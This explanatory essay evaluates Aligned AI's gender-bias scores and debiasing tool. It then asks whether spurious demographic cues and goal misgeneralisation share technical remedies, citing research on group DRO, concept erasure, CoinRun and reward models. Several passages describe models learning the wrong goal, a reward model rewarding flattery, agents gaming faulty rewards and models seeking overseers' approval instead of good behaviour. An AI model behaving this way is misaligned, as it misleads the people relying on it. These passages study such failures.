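On 19 September 2023, Aligned AI and another Oxford organisation, Haia, published faAIr scores for 13 chatbots, using prompts about workplaces and prompts about fictional characters. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, Databricks' Dolly 2.0 and Stability AI's StableLM-Tuned-Alpha showed the most gender bias, and that GPT-J, from the open-source research group EleutherAI, showed the least.

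GPT-4 was the most biased of the 13 models on workplace prompts but ranked near the middle on fiction. It could still have been more biased on fiction than on work, because the founders' slides report that fiction was "more biased than work", measured per token, and other models may have done worse. A single overall ranking could mislead both a company choosing a model to screen job applications and a publisher of children's stories, since the company would care about the workplace results and the publisher would care more about the fiction.

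Researchers had already shown that such bias was common. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (August 2023) reported that four recent models made biased assumptions about men's and women's occupations. That study adapted the existing WinoBias test sentences because the originals had probably appeared in the models' training data. The faAIr study covered more models and put them on one scale. Armstrong told SiliconANGLE that the industry needed numerical benchmarks to track improvements.

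Haia's representative called the study "independent". It was independent of the companies whose models it ranked, but Aligned AI had a commercial interest in the subject because it also developed a tool for removing gender bias. That interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but a buyer would have wanted to see the prompts and the formula.

### What EquitAI did

The slides demonstrate EquitAI by comparing its stories with GPT-3.5's on two prompts. The first prompt begins the plot of a thriller, in which a Professor Julia fails to get tenure in Aramaic languages and asks for something. In GPT-3.5's version, she asks a friend to lend her his boat. A man on board blackmails her into helping him escape the police, who eventually capture him and save her. In EquitAI's version, she asks for a leave of absence, travels to a village in the Middle East to study an ancient manuscript, and has to unravel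 the secrets of a cult terrorising the villagers.

The other prompt asks for a bedtime story about a princess called Sophia and her dragon. In GPT-3.5's story, Sophia is beautiful, and she takes home a baby dragon and cares for it as if it were her child. In EquitAI's story, she is brave and kind. She meets a huge, fierce dragon in a cave, speaks to it without fear and later flies with it.

EquitAI's heroines are clearly more active, and a parent or publisher might well prefer them. But two pairs of stories are not much evidence. Language models usually write a different story each time, so GPT-3.5 might have given Julia the manuscript and the cult on another attempt. The founders don't report in the slides how many stories they generated or how they chose these pairs.

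A more basic problem is that both prompts are about women, although Gorman and Armstrong define bias as a difference between outputs for women and outputs for men. GPT-3.5 might also have written a story in which a Professor Julian is blackmailed on a boat and rescued by the police. If so, its story about Julia was dull but not biased by the founders' definition. They could have tested EquitAI by running faAIr on the same model with and without it and reporting both scores, but the slides contain no such comparison. The slides also don't include a figure for the quality of the stories written with EquitAI, which matters because a model can reduce the difference by writing the same bland story about everyone.

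The slides also don't explain how EquitAI works. The obvious candidate is concept extrapolation, the company's name for extending a learned concept correctly to situations unlike the training data. Its proprietary algorithm for this was called ACE. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested ACE on a video game, but did not test for demographic bias or mention EquitAI. *Aligning AI, before it's too late, with Rebecca Gorman* (2023), an episode of the London Futurists podcast, describes faAIr, EquitAI and ACE as tools the company developed, but does not say that EquitAI used ACE. The public descriptions therefore give no good reason to count EquitAI as a success for concept extrapolation.

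### The filter for toxic language

Aligned AI had better figures for its content filter, which detects toxic or otherwise unacceptable text from chatbots. Kahn (2023) reported two tests in *Some small startups making headway on generative A.I.'s biggest challenges*. On a challenge from Jigsaw, a division of Google, the company's filter caught 97% of the problematic responses and OpenAI's caught about 32%. On a dataset that OpenAI had supplied, Aligned AI's filter scored 93% and OpenAI's scored 79%.

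The gap was 65 percentage points on one test and 14 on the other. OpenAI's filter may have done so much worse on the Jigsaw challenge because the two organisations had different ideas of what counts as unacceptable. Kahn's article also doesn't include the share of harmless text that the filter blocked by mistake. The 97% is hard to judge without that figure, because a useless filter that blocked every message would catch 100% of the toxic ones.

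Gorman herself warned that 97% might not be enough for a large business. If a company's chatbots produced 10,000 toxic messages in a year, a filter that misses 3% would let 300 through.

This product is connected to concept extrapolation. In a September 2023 Fortune article about ACE's results on the video game, Kahn mentions that ACE had "excelled" on an earlier test for detecting toxic language. If both accounts refer to the same algorithm, it had some success with both offensive text and an agent that had learned the wrong goal, which would be modest support for a shared method. But toxic language is a different problem from gender bias, because a filter that catches insults about women can still pass many polite stories in which every nurse is a woman.

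### How the company linked present and future harms

Gorman told Kahn that large language models seem to have many human-like concepts but that they are "very fragile", which is why people can easily trick a new chatbot into misbehaving. Aligned AI was trying to make these concepts more robust. She said the company's intuition was that methods that make chatbots less toxic would also help keep future AI systems from harming people in other ways.

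Gender bias is relevant because a model with a robust concept of a nurse should recognise a man as a nurse, just as a model with a robust concept of harm should recognise harm in situations that were not in its training. Kahn found the idea persuasive and called the company's work a good demonstration that the same research methods can help with both kinds of risk. But the filter results showed only that the company could detect toxic text. The link to future systems was still a prediction, so Gorman's word "intuition" was more accurate than Kahn's "demonstration".

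The slides on gender bias don't include the prediction. Apart from the company's name, they mention alignment only in Armstrong's biography, where it refers to his earlier work. The label appears instead in descriptions of the company. *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, a profile by EnSpire Oxford, the university's entrepreneurship programme, lists EquitAI, ACE and a third tool, ClassifAI, as "advanced methods for AI alignment" that became products, patents and other intellectual property. A reader would assume that EquitAI and ACE address the same problem.

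Tools for reducing gender bias might count as alignment tools if "alignment" is used broadly. According to London Futurists, Aligned AI described its work as getting AI to do more of what it should and less of what it shouldn't. By that description, any tool that makes stories less sexist is an alignment tool. But the founders had announced the company as a response to existential risk, which is the reason for alignment in the narrow sense. A customer who bought EquitAI would have had no evidence that the purchase helped with that risk, except perhaps by funding other research.

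It might have helped in that way. The reader who feared distraction was worried about the founders' time, and it is hard to know how they divided it. They didn't abandon research on wrongly learned goals, since the video game results appeared in the same month as the faAIr ranking. It is unclear whether they would have made more progress without the bias tools.

### A suggestion for policymakers

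In the last part of the slides, Gorman and Armstrong say that they can apply EquitAI to racial bias, and that similar methods would work for nationality, ethnicity, language and religion, and for image generators such as Midjourney. They would first need a way to measure the bias they want to remove. They present these as possible extensions and give no results for them.

They then suggest that policymakers consider whether to require debiasing. The proposal is cautious and reasonable for a forum on internet policy, but such a requirement could also have created customers for EquitAI. Gorman had argued in 2022 that firms would buy alignment tools without regulation. The slides include no test that a debiased model would have to pass and no benchmark for the company's own tool. A law based on faAIr would need to specify which gender differences are legitimate, and a law based on a different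 measure could require different changes to the same model.

Gorman and Armstrong also point out that users of open-source models can remove the debiasing. A government could require a company to debias the chatbot on its website, but would find it much harder to control what people do with a model they have downloaded. This limits what a debiasing requirement could achieve, even if EquitAI worked perfectly.

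### Funding and later work

By September 2023 the company had raised $730,000 from angel investors at a valuation of $24 million. Kahn reported these figures in the article about ACE and the video game. That article does not mention EquitAI, so the figures can't show that investors were paying for work on gender bias. A month earlier, Gorman had told Lev-Ram that the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle. Those inquiries may not have led to sales, and neither journalist named a customer.

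The company's later public work covers other subjects. In early 2025 Armstrong and Gorman wrote about emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. In August 2025, according to Aligned AI (2025) on Bluesky, the company introduced "AI Chaperones", a system for detecting and preventing parasocial relationships, the one-sided attachments people can form with chatbots. That November it launched a podcast in which Gorman discusses AI companions and AI companies' lack of transparency.

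The company was still posting on 11 November 2025, but its posts from that year do not mention faAIr or EquitAI, though it may still offer them. Its newest project applies the alignment label to another harm from current chatbots, so the company still uses the word in a broad sense even though it no longer shows a visible interest in gender bias.

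## Are unwanted demographic cues and wrongly learned goals the same technical problem?

A serious technical argument supports Gorman's intuition that the same methods could help with both present and future harms. A hiring screen that relies on gender and a game-playing agent that heads for the wrong place can fail for the same reason: two rules fit the training data, and the system learned the one its developers didn't want. One definition covers both failures, and similar remedies exist for both, so they can be the same problem in form. There is less evidence that a single tool works on both, and much of it comes from small or artificial tests.

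### Two rules for the same data

Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a thin drain, because doctors had already begun treatment. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain. It will then do well on similar images but badly on patients who have not yet been treated. Lee, Yao and Finn (*Diversify and Disambiguate*, 2022) use this as an example of underspecification, citing D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) for the idea.

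Let L(f) be the average error of a rule f on cases like those in training. For some small number ε, the rules that do well enough in training form the set

F_ε = { f : L(f) ≤ ε }

The training data underspecify the task if this set contains two rules, f and g, that agree in training but not in deployment, when people use the model:

f(x) = g(x) for almost every x in training

f(x) ≠ g(x) for many x in deployment

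More data of the same kind can't show which rule is right, because both rules give the same answers on it, so the developer needs information from another source.

### A thousand biographies

Suppose a company wants a program to tell engineers from nurses by their biographies, and has this invented training set:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 450 | 50 |
| Nurses | 50 | 450 |

A rule that calls every man an engineer and every woman a nurse is right about 900 people, or 90%. Its accuracy is 0% for both female engineers and male nurses.

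The intended rule predicts the label from the work a person describes. If every biography made the work clear, that rule would always be right, which would give it some advantage in ordinary training. But if the descriptions were vague and the intended rule got only 85% right in each group, ordinary training would favour gender, because it minimises average error. If the company had only the 900 typical biographies, gender would predict the label perfectly, and no accuracy figure from that data would reveal a problem.

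Real classifiers make similar mistakes. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that infer people's occupations from online biographies. The classifiers recognised some occupations more reliably for one gender than for the other, and these gaps correlated with the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. Some bias remained even after the researchers deleted first names and pronouns.

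### Training for the worst-off group

One remedy changes what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the data into groups and minimises the error in whichever group has the most:

minimise over f: max over groups g of E[error of f | group g]

The biographies form four groups, one for each combination of profession and gender. The gender rule has an average error of 10% and a worst-group error of 100%. When the biographies are vague, the intended rule has an error of 15% on both measures. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it selects the gender rule. Group DRO minimizes worst-group error, so it selects the intended rule even though its average error is five points higher.

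To use group DRO, developers have to know which cue to worry about and record it for every training example, although the finished model doesn't need that record. The training data also has to include some exceptions to the pattern. If every engineer in the data is male and every nurse is female, there are only two groups, and a model that predicts occupation from gender makes no errors in either.

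Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO can also fail when a large neural network fits all its training examples perfectly, including the exceptions, because almost no training error is then left to reduce in any group. In one task, recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both classified about 95% of new images correctly, but only 41.1% in the worst group.

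Group DRO did much better when the researchers prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by stopping training early. These are the accuracies in the worst group, with the best result for ordinary training in each case:

| Task | Spurious cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | Background | 60.0% | 86.0% |
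| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The algorithm handles gender exactly as it handles a lake in the background of a bird photo. Demographic cues evidently don't need separate mathematics, which is part of what must be true for the two problems to share a method.

### Learning both rules

Lee and colleagues designed DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate") for cases where the labelled data contain no exceptions. Suppose the company has labels for only the 900 typical biographies but can also collect unlabelled ones, including some by female engineers and male nurses. DivDis trains a network with two or more output layers, called heads. Training pushes every head to classify the labelled biographies correctly, and penalises the heads for giving related answers on the unlabelled ones. One head can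 then learn to rely on gender and another on the work described. A person labels a few of the biographies on which the heads disagree, and the company keeps the head that classified them correctly. In principle, one labelled biography of a female engineer could be enough to choose between the heads.

The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' answers, A and B, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

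I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose the unlabelled biographies come equally from all four groups. If both heads use gender, each head's answer can be predicted exactly from the other's, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If one uses gender and the other uses work, it is 0. Lee and colleagues chose this measure over simple disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to a gender-based head would still be using gender, and the mutual information would still be 1 bit.

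If the unlabelled biographies had the same 90–10 split as the original thousand, a head that used gender and a head that used work would still share about 0.53 bits of mutual information. DivDis therefore works best when gender and profession are less closely linked in the unlabelled data.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which the background perfectly predicted the training label. Its accuracy in the worst group was 82.4%, compared with at most 36.0% for three other methods that trained a pair of models or heads. DivDis did worse on celebrity photographs, where gender was the cue. When researchers could tune the methods using group labels, DivDis scored 55.0% in the worst group and another method, JTT, scored 81.1%. Without those labels, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%, a score that would still be poor for a hiring screen.

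### Erasing gender

Developers can also edit a model's representation of a text, the list of numbers it computes from the words. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", removes a chosen concept such as gender while changing the numbers as little as possible. It guards against linear classifiers, which base their decisions on a weighted sum of the numbers. In *LEACE* (2023), researchers proved that such a classifier can predict gender no better than a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for men and women. Their formula makes the averages equal:

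r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x])

Here x is the representation and E[x] is its average. W rescales the data so that all directions vary equally and are uncorrelated, P picks out the part that correlates with gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

To apply this to the thousand biographies, let p be +1 for engineers and −1 for nurses, and let g be +1 for men and −1 for women. Suppose a representation consists of only these two numbers. Their correlation is 0.8, and after LEACE the only information left is p − 0.8g:

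| Group | Number of people | p − 0.8g |
|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 450 | 0.2 |
| Female engineers | 50 | 1.8 |
| Female nurses | 450 | −0.2 |
| Male nurses | 50 | −1.8 |

The average is now 0 for both men and women. Every engineer still has a positive number and every nurse a negative one, so a classifier could get all four groups right. But male engineers and female nurses, who make up 90% of the data, are now only 0.4 apart, whereas their values of p were 2 apart. A classifier would confuse many of them if their biographies were vague. Some information about gender also remains, because among engineers everyone at 1.8 is a woman and everyone at 0.2 is a man.

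*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that developers can't avoid this trade-off when the concept they erase is associated with the task. For example, suppose a linear score averages a for the engineers and b for the nurses in the thousand biographies, regardless of gender. Then the average is 0.9a + 0.1b for men and 0.1a + 0.9b for women, a difference of 0.8(a − b). Erasing gender overall makes this difference zero, so a must equal b, and the score no longer separates engineers from nurses on average. To keep that separation while erasing gender overall, a developer has to let the score differ by gender within the professions.

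He and colleagues therefore proposed a version of LEACE that removes the average gender difference within each profession instead. In this example it would leave p unchanged. People could still guess that an engineer was probably a man, but they could learn nothing more about gender from the representation. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, this version recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost through LEACE. The choice between the two versions resembles the earlier choice between fairness measures. LEACE gives men and women the same average linear score, which resembles equal selection rates. The newer version equalizes those averages among people with the same true label, so it is closer to equal error rates.

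The *LEACE* researchers also tested their method on the biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues, using BERT, an older language model. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions, combined across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations.

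LEACE works on any concept for which someone can supply labels, and its inventors also used it to erase information about parts of speech. It is closely related to the representation editing described earlier. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that one common way of steering a model away from a concept is a special case of LEACE when the data are suitably scaled.

### Biographies as a test for alignment

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also used biographies to test a method that the researchers hoped would help with alignment. The paper discusses the worry that a model trained on human feedback might learn to win its overseers' approval instead of behaving well, because both predict the reward equally well in training. As a simpler case with the same structure, the researchers trained a classifier on biographies of only male professors and female nurses.

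On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's answers matched people's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9%. Its accuracy in the worst group was 24.4%. The researchers then identified the 67 internal features that contributed most to its answers and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. After they retrained the classifier on the original biased data, its accuracy in the worst group was 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data.

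This method, called SHIFT, needs no labelled exceptions, but someone has to recognise which features concern gender. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy on the same task using a different way of finding the features. These experiments support the shared-method claim more directly than most work on bias, since SHIFT's inventors had misaligned behaviour in mind from the start. They tested it only on gender, though, and a feature for "what the overseer wants to hear" could be harder to recognise than one for female pronouns.

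### From wrong cues to wrong goals

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal that happened to coincide with the intended one in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent could still play the game, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end because it had learned to go right.

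Langosco and colleagues pointed out the resemblance to classifiers that use unreliable features. They found that the problem was much smaller when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Those levels serve the same purpose as the female engineers and male nurses in the biographies.

Other examples don't involve rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed a language model ten sample dialogues in which a computer asked for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they gave the model 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

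Shah and colleagues define misgeneralisation broadly as what happens when two versions of a model both do well in training but differ on new cases, which is the same problem as underspecification. For goal misgeneralisation, they also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that it behave as if it were pursuing a different one. The biography classifier arguably meets both conditions, since a little retraining could make it sort people by profession, and it behaves as if its task were to sort them by gender.

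### Aligned AI's CoinRun experiment

Aligned AI approached this problem through concept extrapolation, which means applying a learned concept to new situations. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described an AI that earns rewards for producing happy images. In its training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". If the AI learns to change the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling, so it has to determine whether the face or the word matters. Armstrong wanted it to detect when the face and the word no longer matched and to generate a candidate goal for each.

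A picture contains hundreds of features that could serve as a cue, down to individual curves in a letter. Armstrong said that unlabelled data show which of these features don't always occur together in practice, and therefore which are worth considering as possible cues. He put concept extrapolation at the core of the alignment problem because concepts such as "flourishing" have no rigorous definition across all the futures an AI could bring about. People therefore need a definition that extends at least adequately to those futures.

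The company's ACE algorithm uses unlabelled data to find several candidate rules, much as DivDis does. ACE is proprietary, so readers can't tell exactly how the two differ. Armstrong and colleagues cited DivDis as related work and believed they were the first to apply this kind of approach to an agent that learns from rewards.

For their CoinRun experiment, they trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. They compared it with a baseline that always moved or jumped to the right, whatever was on the screen. The ACE agent trained on levels with the coin at the right and then explored 50 new levels where the coin could be anywhere. It received no rewards in the new levels but saved images from the first 50 time steps. From these images, ACE produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

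One version, the "prudent" agent, pursued the average of the two goals. For the other, a person could look at one image illustrating each goal and choose the correct one. That agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps, using its own estimate of the reward for getting the coin. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on levels with randomly placed coins, 50,000 of them for the standard agent and the same number for the full ACE agent:

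| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, told which goal was right | 71.70% |

The baseline matters because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than the baseline, probably because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The ACE agent went back for the coin in the same situation, so it had learned something about the intended goal.

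The best agent still needed a human to choose between two reward functions. It beat the standard agent by 12.57 points, while the prudent agent beat it by 6.29 without help, so about half of the improvement came with the human choice. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that ACE used no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the rewards in the game, but choosing between two reward functions also gives the agent information about the reward. As in DivDis, the amount of information is very small, and a company could easily provide it.

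The paper's title contains the word "Solving", although the best agent missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. Some of those misses may have been failures of skill, such as dying on the way to the coin, but the percentages don't separate these from cases where the agent wasn't seeking it. Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion more fairly describes success in one test environment as "a good start".

### How the biographies match the game

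Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation with two reward functions. Let R be the intended reward and R′ the unintended one, and let π_R and π_R′ be the policies (ways of choosing actions) that maximise them. An agent with policy π has misgeneralised if

in training: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

in the new setting: π ≈ π_R′, but π_R is different

For the biographies, replace the agent's policy with the classifier's rule f:

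in training: f ≈ f_gender ≈ f_work

in deployment: f ≈ f_gender, but f_work is different

Each part of one problem has a counterpart in the other:

| | Biographies | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Go by the work described | Get the coin |
| Unintended rule | Go by gender | Reach the right-hand end |
| Cases where both rules agree | Male engineers, female nurses | Levels with the coin at the right-hand end |
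| Cases where they differ | Female engineers, male nurses | Levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Unlabelled data | New biographies without a stated profession | Images from 50 new levels |
| Extra information | The true profession of a female engineer | A person's choice between two images |
| Resulting error | The program calls a female engineer a nurse | The agent runs past the coin |

The two problems match exactly if the training data contain only male engineers and female nurses, and approximately if the data include the 100 exceptions. The match also depends on gender no longer predicting the label well in deployment, but some demographic cues remain predictive there.

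A newer remedy for goal misgeneralisation closely resembles group DRO. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied cases such as a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The mouse can learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. They measured an agent's regret in each level, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result:

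regret(π, level) = best achievable return − return of π

Minimax regret training aims to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If the intended rule could classify every biography correctly, a rule's regret in each group would be its error rate there, so minimising the maximum regret would mean minimising the worst group's error, as group DRO does.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training, which maximises the average return, can accept the wrong goal if the levels that reveal the difference are rare enough. If rewards run from 0 to 1, these levels make up a share α of training, and training stops within ε of the best average return, an agent that fully pursues the wrong goal can pass whenever α ≤ ε. The exceptions make up 10% of the biographies, so a company that accepted results 10 points below the best possible could end up with the gender rule. Abdel Sadek and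 colleagues also proved that a policy within ε of the best under minimax regret stays within ε of the best possible return for any mixture of the available levels.

Unlike group DRO, the method doesn't require anyone to name the misleading cue in advance. A second program searches for levels in which the agent does badly, such as mazes with the cheese far from the corner. But it can search only levels that the developers can create, and it needs a reliable reward in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that work on spurious cues in classifiers makes a similar assumption. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

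### Flattery, length and demographic traits in reward models

In preference training, both problems can occur in one system. The reward model, which learns people's preferences and scores the chatbot's answers, is a kind of classifier, so it can learn a spurious cue. If it mistakenly gives high scores to flattery, the chatbot will learn flattery as a goal. This differs from CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent still learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish these cases and call an agent's exploitation of a faulty reward "specification gaming".

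Several recent papers treat demographic bias as one of many spurious cues in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists a preference for long answers, reliance on certain keywords, and the amplification of social biases as examples of the same failure. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, went further and tested one remedy on length, flattery, keywords and discrimination. They trained the reward model to minimise

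preference error + λ × Σ MMD(scores when the cue is z, scores when the cue is z′)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers every pair of values of the cue, such as short and long answers or different demographic groups. An unconditional version compares all answers together. A conditional version makes the comparison separately for answers people preferred and answers they rejected, much as He and colleagues erase gender within each profession.

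To test flattery, Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which the preferred answer began "Yes, you are right" 80% of the time and the rejected answer did so 20% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of test prompts produced this flattery. The unconditional version reduced the figure to 62.64%, and the conditional version to 19.78%.

The discrimination test estimated how much age, race and gender affected the model's decisions about people, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional version and 0.058 with the unconditional one. In the questions about implicit bias, the conditional version increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264, although it had worked best against flattery.

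Of these experiments, this one supports the shared-method claim most directly, because one technique reduced both flattery and average demographic bias. The support is still modest, because the flattery was a single phrase that the researchers had planted, and a developer who chose the best version for one problem would have made part of the other worse.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), when a reward model relies on several correlated cues, penalizing one can push the chatbot towards the others. A length penalty is most likely to push it towards flattery and expressed confidence. If people's preferences also link those cues to demographic traits, a team that shortens its chatbot's answers could also change how the chatbot treats different groups, and would need to test for that.

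## Where do the two problems come apart?

Group DRO, DivDis and ACE all depend on cases in which the unwanted rule gives the wrong answer. CoinRun has many such cases. Once the coin moves, an agent that runs to the right often misses it, and anyone watching can see the mistake. But some demographic cues stay accurate after deployment, and the objection to using those is moral or legal. The claim that the same methods address both problems is weakest for these cues. It is also weak where fairness measures conflict, where group differences are legitimate, and where AI systems have goals nobody has thought to test for.

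### Cues that stay accurate

A spurious cue stops working when the model is applied to new cases, while an impermissible cue may keep working but is wrong or illegal to use. The same trait can be spurious in one setting and impermissible in another.

Suppose the thousand biographies are vague, so that gender predicts the profession correctly for 90% of people and the descriptions of work do so for only 85%. If the company then uses its program in a country where half of all engineers and half of all nurses are women, gender is a spurious cue and its accuracy falls to 50%. If the professions stay as unequal as they were, gender remains the more accurate cue, but every mistake it leads to affects a female engineer or a male nurse. The company has to decide that this matters before it can call gender the wrong cue, and it can't make that decision by collecting more data.

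Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, describe three ways a generalisation about a group can lead to bias. It can be false. It can be true but fragile. For example, older people in the United States may be bad with computers, but Jan, an older colleague, has just arrived from Europe, where older people may be excellent with them. Or it can be true and dependable and still lead to unfair treatment. Women are on average shorter than men, but Bob discriminates against Jan if he leaves her off a basketball team for that reason.

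The CoinRun agent learned a pattern that held only in training, where coins were always on the right. Bob's generalisation about height, by contrast, would still hold if he checked new men and women for years. He could avoid the problem by watching Jan play, and better information about individuals often makes a protected attribute unnecessary. But an employer trying to predict who will leave within five years may find that sex improves the prediction even after accounting for every other fact on the application form.

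*Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) explains that American anti-discrimination law prohibits considering traits such as race and sex in decisions that affect economic opportunity. An employer who considered sex because it predicted well would still violate that prohibition.

Developers can use the same algorithms on both kinds of cue. Group DRO and concept erasure can reduce a model's reliance on gender whether or not gender is a good predictor. The two problems differ in how developers know that they should remove the cue and how they check the result. Developers who stop a bird classifier from relying on the background can expect it to do better on birds in unusual places, but a hiring screen may become less accurate because they succeeded in stopping it from relying on sex.

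Some researchers use "bias" for any deviation from a standard, so the term covers both the bird's background and the applicant's sex. Edenberg and Wood think this neutral usage does harm. Because no one can eliminate every deviation from every standard, people who resist change can dismiss demands for unbiased algorithms as naive, even though the public is asking for an end to prejudice.

### Why a hiring screen can't satisfy every measure

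The fairness measures themselves can conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a single equation. For a hiring screen, it relates four quantities within any one group of applicants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of applicants who would do the job well.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those picked who would do the job well.
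- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the screen rejects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it picks.

In a group of N applicants, Np are suitable, and the screen picks all but a share FNR of them:

suitable applicants picked = N × p × (1 − FNR)

These people make up a share PPV of everyone picked. For each of them, the screen therefore picks (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people:

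unsuitable applicants picked = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the number of unsuitable applicants, N(1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The only useful exception is a screen that never picks an unsuitable applicant. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 50% and 20%:

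| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants picked | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants picked | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The company could equalise the false positive rates by picking 160 unsuitable people from group B, but then only half of those it picked from that group would be suitable. Or it could lower group A's rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but it would have to reject 400 of the 500 suitable people in group A. To equalise selection rates by picking 500 people from each group, it would have to take at least 300 unsuitable people from group B.

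Chouldechova was responding to the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. Among these defendants, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal positive predictive values and false negative rates, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

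The equation takes the base rates as given, but some of the difference between 51% and 39% may come from where police patrol, as with predictive policing, and from racial profiling, as Edenberg and Wood point out.

The choice of which fairness measure to put first depends on how a mistake affects someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold. In one of its examples, lowering one group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 brings both error rates close to the other group's. But people with a score of 0.4 would then get different decisions depending on their group, and an employer who did this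 would be using the protected attribute openly.

### How much the conflict matters in practice

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the possible combinations of error rates and PPV when each may differ between groups by up to a set margin. With no margin there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates, and with a ten-percentage-point margin there were 199,314. With a five-point margin, they found many combinations for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points.

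The invented hiring screen fails this looser test because its false positive rates are 15 points apart. If its positive predictive value were 95% instead of 80%, with the same false negative rate, the false positive rates would be 4.2% and 1.1%, and it would pass. By these measures, the company could do more for fairness by predicting better than by shifting mistakes from one group to the other.

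Bell and colleagues also looked for acceptable selections in five real datasets. On a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates for rural and urban pupils were 12 points apart, they found such selections for programs that picked anywhere from 5% to 90% of pupils. On a German exam with an 18-point gap, they found none. These results show that acceptable selections often exist, but the researchers searched using known outcomes, and a company has to choose applicants before it knows how they will turn out.

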